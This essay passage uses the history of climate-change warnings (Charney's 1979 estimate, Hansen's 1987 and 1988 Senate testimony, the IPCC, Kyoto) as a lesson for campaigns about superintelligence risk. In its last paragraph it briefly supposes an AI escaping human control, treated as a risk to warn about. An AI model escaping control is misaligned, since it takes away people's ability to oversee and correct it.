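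In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Another Academy report, in 1983, recommended more research but no move away from fossil fuels. The White House took a similar approach to superintelligence in 2016.

James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, testified to a Senate committee in November 1987 and attracted little attention. On 23 June 1988, during a heatwave and a severe drought, he told the same committee he was 99% certain that the recent warming was not natural variation. This time he made the front page of the New York Times. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change before the end of the year. The panel published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed a climate treaty in 1992.

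Hansen's two appearances support the view that timing is crucial. He gave much the same warning to the same committee seven months apart, and the biggest change in between was the weather. But the groundwork mattered once senators were listening. Climate scientists had an agreed range for the warming, computer models and enough specialists to fill an international panel. They had also kept their credibility through more than 20 years of warnings without an obvious disaster, perhaps because most of the warnings were technical reports with cautious forecasts. The work before 1988 was nearly all briefing and preparation, so we can learn little from it about whether an early mass campaign would have helped.

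Climate scientists had measured carbon dioxide continuously since 1958 and could show officials that it was rising, whereas in 2019 nobody could measure how close AI was to escaping human control. Even so, the climate scientists' groundwork did not produce binding rules quickly. The 1992 climate treaty set no enforceable limits on emissions. The first enforceable limits, agreed at Kyoto in 1997, came into force in 2005, without the United States.
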